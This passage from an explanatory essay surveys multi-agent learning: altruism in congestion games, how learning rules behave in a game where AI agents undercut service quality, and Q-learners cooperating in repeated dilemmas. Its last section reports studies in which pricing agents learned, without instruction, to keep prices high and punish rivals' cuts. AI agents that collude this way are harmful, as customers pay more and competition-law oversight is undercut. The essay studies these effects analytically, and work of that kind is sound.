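The trend reverses when players can use combinations of resources, such as routes made up of several roads. For players who each give a weight of α to the total cost and 1 − α to their own, Chen and colleagues cite a limit of (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) on the ratio of the worst equilibrium's total cost to the optimum. The worst equilibrium can therefore cost 2.5 times the optimum with selfish players and 3 times with fully altruistic ones, even though the altruists all want to minimise the same total. The best equilibrium improves, from at most twice the optimum with selfish players to the optimum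 itself with fully altruistic ones.

Altruism can keep a bad outcome in place when players share the cost of a facility. Suppose ten towns split the cost of an old water plant, and a new plant could serve them all for 1 million a year. A selfish town will leave for the new plant alone if its tenth of the old plant's cost is more than 1 million, so the old plant can survive only if it costs 10 million a year or less. A town that cares only about the total cost will never leave alone, because the other nine would keep the old plant running and its departure would add 1 million to the total. If each town gives half its weight to the total and half to its own cost, the old plant can survive at a cost of up to 20 million. In general, with n players who each give weight α to the total and 1 − α to their own cost, the worst equilibrium can cost n/(1 − α) times the optimum. The altruistic towns would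 all prefer to move together, but staying is still an equilibrium because no town prefers to move alone.

*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) gives conditions under which a larger share of altruists in a mix of selfish and altruistic drivers never increases total travel time. The network must be series-parallel, every driver must have access to every permitted route, and drivers must be free to combine connected roads in any way that leads to their destination. Hill and Brown call a network that meets this last condition *Braess-resistant*, after Braess's paradox, in which opening an extra road makes everyone's trip longer.

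The three-road network fails the condition of equal access. If we open the tunnel to the self-driving cars, they no longer use the detour, because the tunnel takes 1 and the detour takes 2. The human drivers still fill the bridge, but everyone's trip takes 1. If the altruistic self-driving cars then grow to three quarters of the traffic, only the remaining quarter uses the bridge, and total travel time falls to 0.875.

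Restrictions on combining roads can do harm even if they apply to everyone. In an example by Hill and Brown, two units of traffic can take a bypass or make a trip in two stages, with a choice of two roads at each stage. One of the four combinations is forbidden. Total travel time is 4 if everyone is selfish but can rise to 5 if half of the drivers are altruistic. These totals result if the bypass has a delay of 3, each stage has one road with a delay equal to the traffic on it and one with a fixed delay of 1, and drivers can't combine the two fixed-delay roads. With half of the drivers altruistic, the selfish drivers take both roads that can get congested, and the altruists take the bypass to avoid adding to the congestion. Without the ban, the altruists can take the two fixed-delay roads instead, and the total returns to 4.

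In both examples, the harm arises because altruists leave a congested road for a much slower one and selfish drivers take their place. Equal access and free combination prevent this by giving altruists the same good alternatives as everyone else. These conditions are hard to meet on real roads. An ordinary street grid, for example, is not series-parallel, because its cross streets link parallel routes at intermediate points. Outside series-parallel networks, altruists can increase congestion even with equal access.

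## What learning rules do in the quality game

Most AI agents acquire their behaviour by trying actions and repeating the ones that bring high rewards, rather than by reasoning through layers of belief about each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect such learners to reach (0, 0) in the quality game too, if they consider only their own utility. They give no-regret learning, Q-learning with random exploration and gradient ascent as examples, but they state the claim in one sentence, without a proof.

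All three are forms of *own-utility learning*, in which each agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward and treats the other agent as part of the environment. When two such agents play the quality game repeatedly, they can't base a choice on what the other did in the previous round, as learners with memory can. The past affects them only through the scores, estimates or probabilities they carry forward. The claim holds for several standard rules of this kind, but it has more exceptions than its wording suggests.

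### How the rules work

An agent's *regret* for a quality level is how much more it would have earned per round by always choosing that level, if the other agent's choices had stayed the same. In *no-regret learning*, the agent's highest regret falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other agent does. One way to achieve this is *regret matching*, in which the agent chooses each level with a probability proportional to its regret and ignores levels with negative regret. Suppose that both agents choose 7 in the first round and get 9. Level 6 would have earned 10 and no other level more than 9, so both choose 6 in the second round and get 8. Each has now averaged 8.5, but would have averaged 9 by always choosing 5 or always choosing 6. In the third round, each agent chooses 5 or 6 with equal probability.

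*Exponential weights* is another no-regret rule. The agent scores each level by the total that level would have earned so far. It then chooses each level with probability proportional to e^(η × score), where η is the learning rate.

A Q-learner needs to see only its own payoff. It keeps one estimate, Q, for each level. After it has chosen a level and received a payoff r, it updates the estimate for that level alone:

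new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q).

If α is 0.05 and the old estimate is 5, a payoff of 9 raises the estimate to 5.2. The agent usually chooses the level with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by choosing a level at random. Versions that account for future rewards add their discounted value to r.

A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best policy if its learning rates and exploration meet certain conditions. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) explains why this guarantee fails when several Q-learners interact. The proof assumes an environment that responds only to its current state, but another Q-learner acts on estimates that depend on the whole history of play.

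In *gradient ascent*, the agent assigns a probability to each level. It repeatedly adjusts these probabilities slightly in the direction that raises its expected payoff fastest, treating the other agent's probabilities as fixed. Levels that earn more than the average level gain probability, and the others lose it.

It matters that the agent adjusts probabilities rather than the quality itself. Suppose quality could take any value and each agent followed the slope of its payoff in its own quality. The agent with the lower quality would gain by raising it slightly, since it would still have the whole bonus, while the other agent's payoff would be flat. The bonus switches abruptly from one agent to the other at the tie, but the slope on either side does not reflect this. The lower agent would therefore climb until it slightly overtook the other, the other would then climb in turn, and both would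 end up near 7.

Randomising restores the incentive to undercut because a small rise in an agent's average quality then makes it more likely to lose the bonus. If both agents add normally distributed noise to the same average quality, well inside the range, the slope points towards lower quality as long as the noise's standard deviation is below about 2.3.

### A descent from random play

In a simple version of the descent, both agents start by choosing among the eight levels at random. At each later stage, each agent plays its best reply to what the other did in the stage before, mixing evenly when two levels are equally good. The table gives the average payoff of each level at every stage, with the best replies in bold.

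| Other agent plays | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any level** | 3.75 | 4.13 | 4.38 | **4.50** | **4.50** | 4.38 | 4.13 | 3.75 |
| **4 or 3** | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | **6** | **6** | 5 | 4 |
| **3 or 2** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | **5** | **5** | 4 |
| **2 or 1** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | **4** | **4** |
| **1 or 0** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | **3** |
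| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **2** |

The service improves at first. Two agents that choose at random deliver an average quality of only 2.19, because the lower of their two numbers counts, while two agents that mix 4 and 3 deliver 3.25. Quality then falls by 1 at each stage until it reaches 0.25, and after that it falls to 0.

Gradient ascent initially moves in the same direction. In the first row, the average payoff over all levels is 4.19. Levels 2 to 5 have above-average payoffs and gain probability, while level 0 loses probability as fast as level 7. The equilibrium choice becomes attractive only after the agents have largely abandoned the higher levels.

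### Rules that eliminate the higher levels

The *replicator dynamics*, a continuous-time version of exponential weights, is the easiest to analyse. The probability of each level grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the agent's average payoff. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) gives a short proof that this rule eliminates any strictly dominated action if every action starts with positive probability.

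For level 7, the proof starts from the mix of lower levels that dominates it, which earns at least 0.04 more than level 7 against every possible choice. The growth rate of a probability is also the rate at which its logarithm rises. So the average of the logarithms of the lower levels' probabilities, weighted as in the mix, rises faster than the logarithm for level 7 by at least 0.04 per unit of time. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so their logarithms can't exceed 0, and the logarithm for level 7 must therefore fall without limit. If the agent starts with equal probabilities, then whatever the other agent does, level 7 has a probability of at most e^(−0.04t) at time t, which is below 1% after about 115 units of time.

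Once the other agent plays level 7 less than about 3% of the time, a similar mix does better than level 6 on average, so level 6 is eliminated next. The argument continues down to level 0.

Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, proved that a wider class of rules eliminates dominated actions. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* that the result also covers actions that become dominated only after others have been eliminated. In the simplest rules of this class, an action's growth depends on an increasing function of its payoff that is either a straight line or bends upwards. If the function bends downwards, so that the agent responds less and less to additional payoff, dominated actions can survive in some games.

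Viossat's construction shows how an agent can learn to choose a dominated action. Suppose two risky actions yield 0 or 100 in opposite circumstances and a safe action always yields 40. An even mix of the risky actions always averages 50, so it dominates the safe one. But an agent that responds to the square root of payoffs values each risky action at 5 on average and the safe one at 6.3. If the circumstances keep alternating, the agent settles on the safe action.

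The replicator dynamics can fail similarly if the agent updates in discrete rounds, although small enough steps remove the problem. *Survival of dominated strategies* (2011) proves that every rule that meets four mild conditions, including continuity, leaves a strictly dominated action in use in some game.

These exceptions matter in the quality game, where only mixtures dominate levels 7 to 2, but they don't show that the descent would stop there. Level 6 never has a lower payoff than level 7, so any rule that favours actions with higher payoffs makes level 7 rarer relative to level 6 as long as the other agent still plays level 6 or 7.

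### What the absence of regret guarantees

Conitzer and Oesterheld's first example, no-regret learning, is a guarantee that many learning rules satisfy, and it has a weaker and a stronger form. An agent's *swap regret* is what it would have gained per round by switching from one level to another whenever it chose the first, for instance by playing 6 in every round where it played 7. The agent may choose a different replacement for each level.

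If both agents' swap regret vanishes, their average play converges to the set of *correlated equilibria*. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over outcomes such that, if a referee drew an outcome from it and told each agent only its own action, no agent could gain by playing a different one.

In the quality game, the only correlated equilibrium puts all the probability on (0, 0). Suppose the highest level that an equilibrium ever assigns to either agent were above 0. An agent assigned that level would know that the other will not choose anything higher, so it would do better with a lower level, by the same argument that showed 7 is never a best choice. Agents without swap regret must therefore play (0, 0) in nearly every round in the long run. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022) note in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* that whenever repeated elimination leaves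 a single outcome, the only correlated equilibrium puts all the probability on that outcome.

Ordinary no-regret learning guarantees less. Average play converges to the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, where an agent's only alternative is to commit itself to one fixed level before the referee tells it anything. Some coarse correlated equilibria of the quality game are almost as good as (7, 7). The following one is a calculation for this game, not a published example. Both agents play 7 in two thirds of the rounds and both play 5 in the remaining third. Each gets (2 × 9 + 7)/3, or 8.33, on average. An agent that chose the same level in every round instead would get:

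| Fixed level | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average payoff** | 7.67 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

No fixed level earns more than 8.33, so neither agent has regret, and the humans get an average quality of 6.33. The agents do have swap regret, because an agent would have gained 1 in every round by playing 6 instead of 7 and 4 instead of 5.

A programmer could build agents that play this way. Each would repeat the sequence 7, 7, 5 until the other departed from it, then switch permanently to regret matching. Such an agent has no regret in the long run against any opponent, so it satisfies the definition of no-regret learning, and it never goes near 0. It isn't memoryless, because it has to react to the other agent's last move.

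Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, show how weak the no-regret guarantee can be. In one of their examples, two agents try to match each other's choice of A or B, and each option has a strictly dominated duplicate that gives a slightly lower payoff. If the agents switch together between the duplicate of A and the duplicate of B, spending half of the time on each, they always match. An agent that always played the original A instead would match only half of the time. So the agents have no regret even though they play only dominated actions.

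The same paper supports Conitzer and Oesterheld, because it proves that particular no-regret rules do better than the guarantee. Regret matching, a family of related rules and exponential weights all lead to the unique equilibrium in two-player games that repeated elimination can solve. An agent using regret matching or one of the related rules plays only levels with positive regret. When its highest regret is small, any such level is almost a best reply to the average of the other agent's past choices. The agents therefore end up following best replies, much as in the descent from random play.

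### How long the descent takes

A proof that agents reach the equilibrium eventually is of little use as a prediction if they need more rounds than they will ever play. Wu and colleagues found that many standard rules can be this slow. Their test case is a game they call "diamond in the rough". With three actions each, and before scaling, the payoffs are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 1, −c | 1, −c |
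| **2** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −c |
| **3** | −c, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Higher actions have higher payoffs, but an agent suffers a large loss, c, if its action is too far above the other's. The row agent can play one action higher than the column agent without this loss, but the column agent cannot play any higher than the row agent. For the row agent, action 2 is always better than action 1. Once the row agent stops playing 1, the column agent can safely give up 1 too, then the row agent can give up 2, and so on. With K actions, the agents must eliminate 2K − 2 actions in total to reach (K, K), which is the only equilibrium and the best outcome for both.

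Wu and colleagues prove that a family of rules that includes exponential weights and a form of gradient ascent can take exponentially long in the number of actions, K, to reach equilibrium. If c is at least 3K² and the learning rates never increase, then with probability at least 1/4, one of the agents is still not playing its equilibrium action after 3^(K−2) rounds. For 20 actions, that is about 387 million rounds. The result holds even if the agents observe what every action would have earned.

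The delay comes from scores built up in earlier rounds. Each action looks profitable until the other agent switches to another action, and by then it has a high score. A better action needs a number of rounds proportional to all the time already passed to overtake that score. Each elimination therefore multiplies the time taken so far.

Even the stronger guarantee doesn't prevent this. Wu and colleagues consider a game with K and c both equal to 10 and one of the fastest known rules for reducing swap regret. After 10^13 rounds, the rule guarantees a correlated equilibrium to within 10^−9. Yet average play that meets this standard may never include the true equilibrium, and may give the agents at most half the welfare they would get there.

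Wu and colleagues did not prove these bounds for the quality game, but the same kind of delay occurs there. It is easiest to calculate for *fictitious play*, a rule in the family they studied, in which an agent plays the best reply to the average of the other's past choices. Suppose both agents start at 7 and break ties in favour of the lower level. They play 7 once, 6 once, 5 twice, 4 four times, 3 eight times, 2 sixteen times and 1 thirty-two times, and first play 0 in round 65. Undercutting the current level by one would have earned 1 less than playing it in each round the other agent spent above that level, but earns 1 more in each round the other spends at it. The agents therefore stay at each new level for as many rounds as they had played before reaching it.

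In the finer versions of the game, the delay is enormous. With a step of 0.01 and a bonus of 0.03, undercutting the current level now earns 0.005 more per round but would have earned 0.01 less in every earlier round. The agents must therefore stay at each level for twice as long as they have already played, which triples the total number of rounds at each of about 700 levels. They would need more than 10^333 rounds to reach 0, and after a billion rounds the quality would still be 6.81. So if agents start near the top and weigh all their experience equally, near-perfect alignment protects the humans for any practical length of time.

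This protection disappears if the agents gradually discount old rounds. Suppose they estimate each level's payoff with a running average that gives the latest round a weight of 5%, and update every level's estimate in every round. They then leave each level after at most 22 rounds, because by then recent play outweighs everything before it. The descent through 700 levels takes around 15,000 rounds.

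Wu and colleagues propose speeding up learning by having agents give less weight to old payoffs. They start from Exp3, a version of exponential weights for agents that see only their own payoffs. Exp3 divides each payoff by the probability of the chosen action, to correct for how rarely the agent tries some actions. Their variant, *Exp3-DH*, also multiplies old scores by (t/(t + 1))^β in round t, where β is a fixed number. A payoff from round s therefore has a weight of (s/t)^β by round t. If β is 14, a payoff from halfway back counts only 0.006% as much as a current one. When all the agents use this rule with a suitable β, they eliminate all iteratively dominated actions in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

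In simulations of the diamond game with 20 actions and noisy payoffs, five existing algorithms completed only 5 or 6 of the 38 eliminations in 100 million rounds, while Exp3-DH did far better. Wang and colleagues later found an even faster procedure. Each agent in turn tests all its actions while the others keep theirs fixed, and then all the agents switch to their best replies. In the quality game, agents that started at (7, 7) would drop one level per stage and reach (0, 0) after seven stages.

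Faster elimination is an advantage in the diamond game because the equilibrium is the best outcome, but in the quality game it would only make the loss come sooner. Wu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the quality game, a simulation of George Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Buyers won't pay more than an average car is worth, so the owners of the best cars withdraw, which lowers the average and drives out the next best. In equilibrium, nobody offers a car. With 50 or 200 sellers, the market approached this collapse much faster when everyone used Exp3-DH than with the older algorithms.

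### Q-learners that return to cooperation

A Q-learner with a fixed α may not reach the equilibrium quickly, even though it forgets quickly, because it learns only about the action it takes. This can produce cooperation even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is strictly dominant.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied two Q-learners, Alice and Bob, who each have $2 and can keep it or put it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, which is between 1 and 2, and they share it equally. If both contribute, each ends up with 2g dollars. If neither does, each keeps $2. If only one contributes, the contributor ends up with g dollars and the other player with 2 + g. Whatever the other player does, keeping the money pays 2 − g dollars more than contributing.

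The learners had no memory of past rounds. They explored 10% of the time and had an α of 0.05. In simulations, they learned to defect only when g was low. When g was higher, they mostly cooperated, with short spells of defection.

The cycle begins with both learners cooperating. Occasionally one explores and finds that defecting has a higher payoff, so its estimate for defection slowly rises. Suppose Alice's estimate for defection overtakes her estimate for cooperation first. She starts to defect, which lowers Bob's payoff from cooperating, and he soon defects too. Mutual defection has a low payoff, so both learners' estimates for defection fall fast. Their estimates for cooperation hardly change, because they now cooperate only when they explore. Alice's estimate for cooperation still reflects what she earned while Bob was also cooperating, and it soon exceeds her estimate for defection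 again. Both return to cooperation at nearly the same time, so neither cooperates alone long enough to learn how low the payoff for that is.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The two learners' estimates move together because each learner's payoffs depend on what both do, even though neither punishes the other or intends to cooperate.

They also derived when cooperation can happen, using a continuous-time approximation in which both learners start with the same estimates. If the exploration rate ε is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g), the learners always end up defecting. Below this threshold, some starting estimates lead to defection and others to cooperation. The Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, has the same incentives as this game with g = 1.5, which puts the threshold at about 42%. At the more common exploration rate of 10%, their formula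 implies that learners in the cooperative state prefer cooperation about 97% of the time. If the learners start with different estimates, the approximation becomes chaotic, but the formula still closely matches the shares of cooperation in the simulations.

*Learned Collusion* (2023) also finds cooperative, disorganised and defective phases among Q-learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It traces the alternation between these phases to what it calls Q-traps, in which a learner that doesn't keep track of the state of its environment stays in a bad state for a long time. More exploration and faster learning help it escape the trap but also make it leave the good state sooner.

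Cooperation disappears if the learners update all their estimates equally fast. For example, an agent can update them all at once if it can work out what every action would have earned in a round. Alice would then see, as soon as Bob defected, that cooperating had become the worse choice. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such learners find a dominant strategy whenever one exists. So whether Conitzer and Oesterheld's claim about Q-learning holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on what feedback the agents get and how much they explore.

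The theory does not settle how learners behave in the quality game. Banchio and Mantegazza extend their result to games without a dominant strategy, but only for actions that a single other action strictly dominates. No action in the quality game is dominated this way at the start, so the theorem does not rule out any of the eight levels. Their analysis of learners that update one estimate at a time also does not show how two such learners would behave with eight levels to choose from.

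The closest evidence comes from price competition, where undercutting works similarly. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated two firms that used Q-learning to choose among 100 prices between 0.01 and 10, with costs of 2 per unit. The firm with the lower price won all the customers. There were two equilibria, one with both firms charging about 2.03 and the other with both charging about 2.13. Firms that updated their estimates for all prices in each round reached competitive prices, while firms that updated only the estimate for the price they had just charged kept their prices higher. Their customers therefore paid more, but in the quality game the same failure to learn would give the humans a better service.

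## Reinforcement learners that remember past rounds

The Q-learners in the previous section couldn't punish a defection because they had no memory of past rounds. Agents that remember even one round can punish defection, which can make cooperation an equilibrium.

### Why repetition changes the equilibria

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 and 0 if only one defects), and both use the grim trigger. The weight γ that they give to the next round's payoff, called the discount factor, can stand for impatience or for the probability that there will be another round. An agent that always cooperates gets

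3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

An agent that defects gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

4 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4(1 − γ) + γ, or γ ≥ 1/3. If γ is the probability of another round, a game at this threshold lasts only 1.5 rounds on average. The threshold was lower in the quality game, at 1/8. An agent that departs from the best outcome gains 1 in either game, but the punishment then lowers its payoff by 7 per round in the quality game and by 2 here.

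The grim trigger is one of many equilibria of the repeated game. According to a family of results called the folk theorem, if the agents are patient enough, equilibria can sustain almost any average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each agent gets more than it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this condition sets only a minimum for each agent, so the theorem generally allows equilibria with high welfare.

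It also allows very poor ones. For example, one agent could cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round, which gives them 1.5 and 3.5 on average. If the first agent ever defects, both defect from then on and it gets 1 per round, so it does better to keep cooperating. As in the quality game, playing the bad equilibrium in every round remains an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. Repetition therefore adds good equilibria without removing the bad one, and which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how they learn.

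### Strategies with one round of memory

An agent that remembers only the last round has four situations to deal with, and it can cooperate or defect in each, so it has 16 strategies that involve no randomising. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, worked out which of these two reinforcement learners could settle on. The learners take turns, and each finds its best strategy against the other's current one. Only three strategies are stable when both agents use them. With the payoffs used here, their formulas give:

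| Strategy | After both cooperated | After both defected | After only one cooperated | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | Defect | Defect | Defect | γ has any value |
| **Grim trigger** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | γ > 1/3 |
| **Pavlov** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | γ > 1/2 |

*Pavlov* is also called "win-stay, lose-shift" because an agent that uses it repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 4 and changes it after a payoff of 0 or 1. If one agent defects against another that plays Pavlov, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so defecting lowers its total discounted payoff if γ is more than 1/2.

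Tit for tat, which copies the other agent's last action, is not on the list, although it is famous for winning tournaments of the repeated game. After a single defection, two agents that use it take turns defecting and average 2 each per round. An agent with a γ above 1/3 would do better to cooperate after the other's defection and go back to getting 3 in every round.

The difference between Pavlov and the grim trigger matters for learners because they defect by accident when they explore. Suppose each agent departs from its strategy in 1% of rounds. Two Pavlov agents recover from a slip within two rounds and spend about 96% of rounds in mutual cooperation. Two one-round grim trigger agents return to cooperation only if both slip in the same round, so they mutually cooperate in about 0.5% of rounds.

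### What early learners selected

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested several kinds of Q-learner in the repeated game. All of them learned to play optimally against an opponent that always played tit for tat. Tit for tat is a fixed rule, so the learners faced a stable environment.

All the learners had difficulty against another Q-learner. The opponent kept changing as it learned, and neither agent started with knowledge that would have favoured cooperation. Sandholm and Crites varied how many rounds the learners remembered, how long they explored and whether they stored their estimates in a table or a recurrent neural network. A recurrent network can in theory retain information from any earlier round, but the learners with longer histories, tables and longer exploration did best.

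Later experiments produced cooperation more readily, but under particular conditions. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Vassiliades and Christodoulou (2010) used an evolutionary algorithm that quickly found payoffs that encourage cooperation while keeping the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) trained two Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95 and an exploration rate that gradually fell to zero. Averaged over 20 runs, both learned to cooperate, but the result depended heavily on how quickly exploration declined, and cooperation took a very long time to emerge.

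Their payoffs were 0, −1, −2 and −3, so defecting once gains 1 and a round of mutual defection loses 1 compared with mutual cooperation. By Usui and Ueda's formula, Pavlov would need a discount factor above 1, which is impossible. If the learners remembered one round, something other than Pavlov must have kept them cooperating. The grim trigger is one candidate, since it needs a discount factor of only more than 1/2 at these payoffs.

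*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used small neural networks instead of tables and studied behaviour over time instead of single choices. In its Gathering game, two agents move around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. They can also fire a beam, and an agent that is hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no reward in itself, but it lets the attacker collect all the apples while the other is out. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated frequent firing as defection.

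Each agent used own-utility learning to train a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates each action's value from what the agent sees. After 40 million steps, the agents were highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the opponent for a long time. They were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or a hit removed the opponent only briefly. When training changed how often the agents fired, it nearly always made them fire more.

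In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey. When one catches it, the other also gets a reward if it is close enough. The wolves hunted together more often when the reward for a joint capture was larger or when the other wolf could get it from further away. Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs of cooperative and defecting behaviour in each game and found a Prisoner's Dilemma in both. But they also found that the same change to the set-up can encourage cooperation in one game and discourage it in the other. Knowing that a situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore not enough to predict what these learners will do.

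The networks in these experiments received only the current view of the grid. An agent could react to an opponent taking aim, but it could not retaliate for an earlier attack unless the effects were still visible. The aggression in Gathering is therefore weak evidence about deep Q-learners that can retaliate. In a later experiment, deep Q-learners whose input was the previous round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma ended up cooperating.

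### How two copies can learn Pavlov

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) presents that experiment alongside a proof. The two agents remember one round and learn by *self-play*, which here means that they are copies of one program and share a single table of estimates. They begin by defecting in every situation but, under certain conditions, end up playing Pavlov.

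The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. Let γ be 0.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, so that a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5, and a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 2.5. Suppose the agents don't explore, the last round was mutual defection and the table starts with these estimates:

| Last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
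| **Both defected** | 4 | 5 |
| **Both cooperated** | 6 | 6.5 |

At first, both agents defect and get 1 each round. Each agent's estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 5 towards 2.5. Once it drops below 4, cooperating looks better, and both agents switch.

After the resulting round of mutual cooperation, they still prefer to defect, because 6.5 is more than 6, so they alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Defecting after mutual cooperation now leads to payoffs of 1, 3, 1, 3 and so on, which are worth 4.375. The estimate of 6.5 falls towards that value, and when it drops below 6, the agents start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too. From then on they get 3 in every round, and the estimate for cooperating rises towards 7.5, so they have no reason to change again.

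This process requires the shared table. Because both agents use it, they switch to cooperation in the same round, and neither learns that cooperating alone yields 0.

The starting estimates also have to be optimistic, but not too optimistic. In this example, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 2.5 and 4.375. If it started at 2, the estimate for defecting would never fall below 2, and the agents would defect forever. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 4.375 and 7.5, and above the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. In simulations by Bertrand and colleagues, the learners did not reach Pavlov when the starting estimates broke one of the conditions. Pavlov must also be stable under the payoffs and discount factor, which here requires γ to be above 1/2.

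The guarantee is weaker when the agents explore. If the learning rate and the exploration rate are small enough, the agents are very likely to reach either Pavlov or the alternating strategy from the middle of the process, whose average payoff is only 2. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of the two rates, using the common-pool game from the previous section with a growth factor g of 1.8. The agents cooperated more often when both rates were low, and they never cooperated when they explored 20% of the time. The settings were favourable to cooperation, because Pavlov is stable in that game at any discount factor above 1/8, and the agents' discount factor was 0.6.

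In deep Q-learning, the starting estimates come from a network's random initial weights, so Bertrand and colleagues could not set them directly. They first trained the network against a random opponent for 500 iterations, which taught it to defect in every situation. They then had it play against itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%. The agents began to cooperate in one situation after another and reached Pavlov after around 6,000 iterations.

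Bertrand and colleagues say self-play is the main limitation of their proof. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which agents with separate tables still cooperated most of the time. Those agents kept switching between strategies but played Pavlov more often than any other.

### Learners can stay in almost any equilibrium

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result, a folk theorem for learning agents, that makes cooperation look less like the natural end point. It covers any average payoffs that give each agent more than it could secure against the others' worst fixed actions. If the agents are patient enough, some equilibrium with limited memory comes as close to these payoffs as we like, and any agent that departs from it loses something. Q-learners whose estimates start near the ones that support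 this equilibrium will, with high probability, keep to it forever, provided their learning rates are small and shrink over time. The paper also extends the analysis to gradient learning and the replicator dynamics.

The theorem covers both mutual cooperation and the lopsided arrangement in which the agents get 1.5 and 3.5. The same argument about starting values applies to defecting in every round, because an agent that cooperates against a constant defector always loses 1. So learners with memory can remain in the worst equilibrium or in the best. The theorem doesn't establish where they will end up if they start far from any equilibrium.

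This is consistent with the proof about Pavlov, even though the agents in that proof defect at first and then stop. Their early estimates are far from the ones that would make defection permanent. In the example, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection was 4, while agents that had settled on defection would value it at 0 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5.

Conitzer and Oesterheld's expectation that learners maximizing their own utility will reach the bad equilibrium therefore does not extend to repeated games with memory. Two programs with the same learning rule and goals can end up with a payoff of 3 each or 1 each, depending on their starting estimates, how much they explore and whether they share a table of estimates. Developers make all of these choices, often without realizing that they affect cooperation.

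### Pricing agents that keep prices high

For two firms that sell the same product, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other. By 2015, a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers used software to set their prices, according to Bertrand and colleagues. They review several studies of pricing software that learns.

In the best-known of these, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. In the basic version, each of two firms chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices. Grondin and colleagues calculate that each firm's table therefore had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The learners kept prices high by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. Klein (2021) reported similar behaviour in a market where firms take turns setting prices. Nobody had programmed the learners to collude, and they did not communicate.

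The memoryless pricing agents in the previous section also charged high prices, but only because they had learned too little about the alternatives. A firm with better software could have profited by undercutting them. If firms whose agents remember past rounds have reached an equilibrium in which rivals punish a price cut, better software doesn't help a firm that acts alone, and customers can't count on any firm to cut its price.

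There is also some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software based on machine learning spread after 2017. Bertrand and colleagues report that the software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it. This fits collusion better than the idea that the software sets better prices, because better prices should also have helped a station that adopted the software alone. Grondin and colleagues argue, however, that such studies can't separate the two explanations, because firms may introduce better pricing models and learning agents at the same time.

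They also doubt that high prices would survive if firms configured their agents differently. Earlier simulations had changed the learning settings for all the agents together, but when Grondin and colleagues gave the agents different settings, it became hard to reach outcomes in which every firm made unusually high profits. Firms could restore those outcomes by using the same pre-trained program or by agreeing on the settings, but the US Federal Trade Commission has argued in a brief that existing competition law covers both practices. High prices also returned when Grondin and colleagues gave an agent a second objective and had it model the behaviour of the others, so differences between firms may protect against high prices only temporarily.

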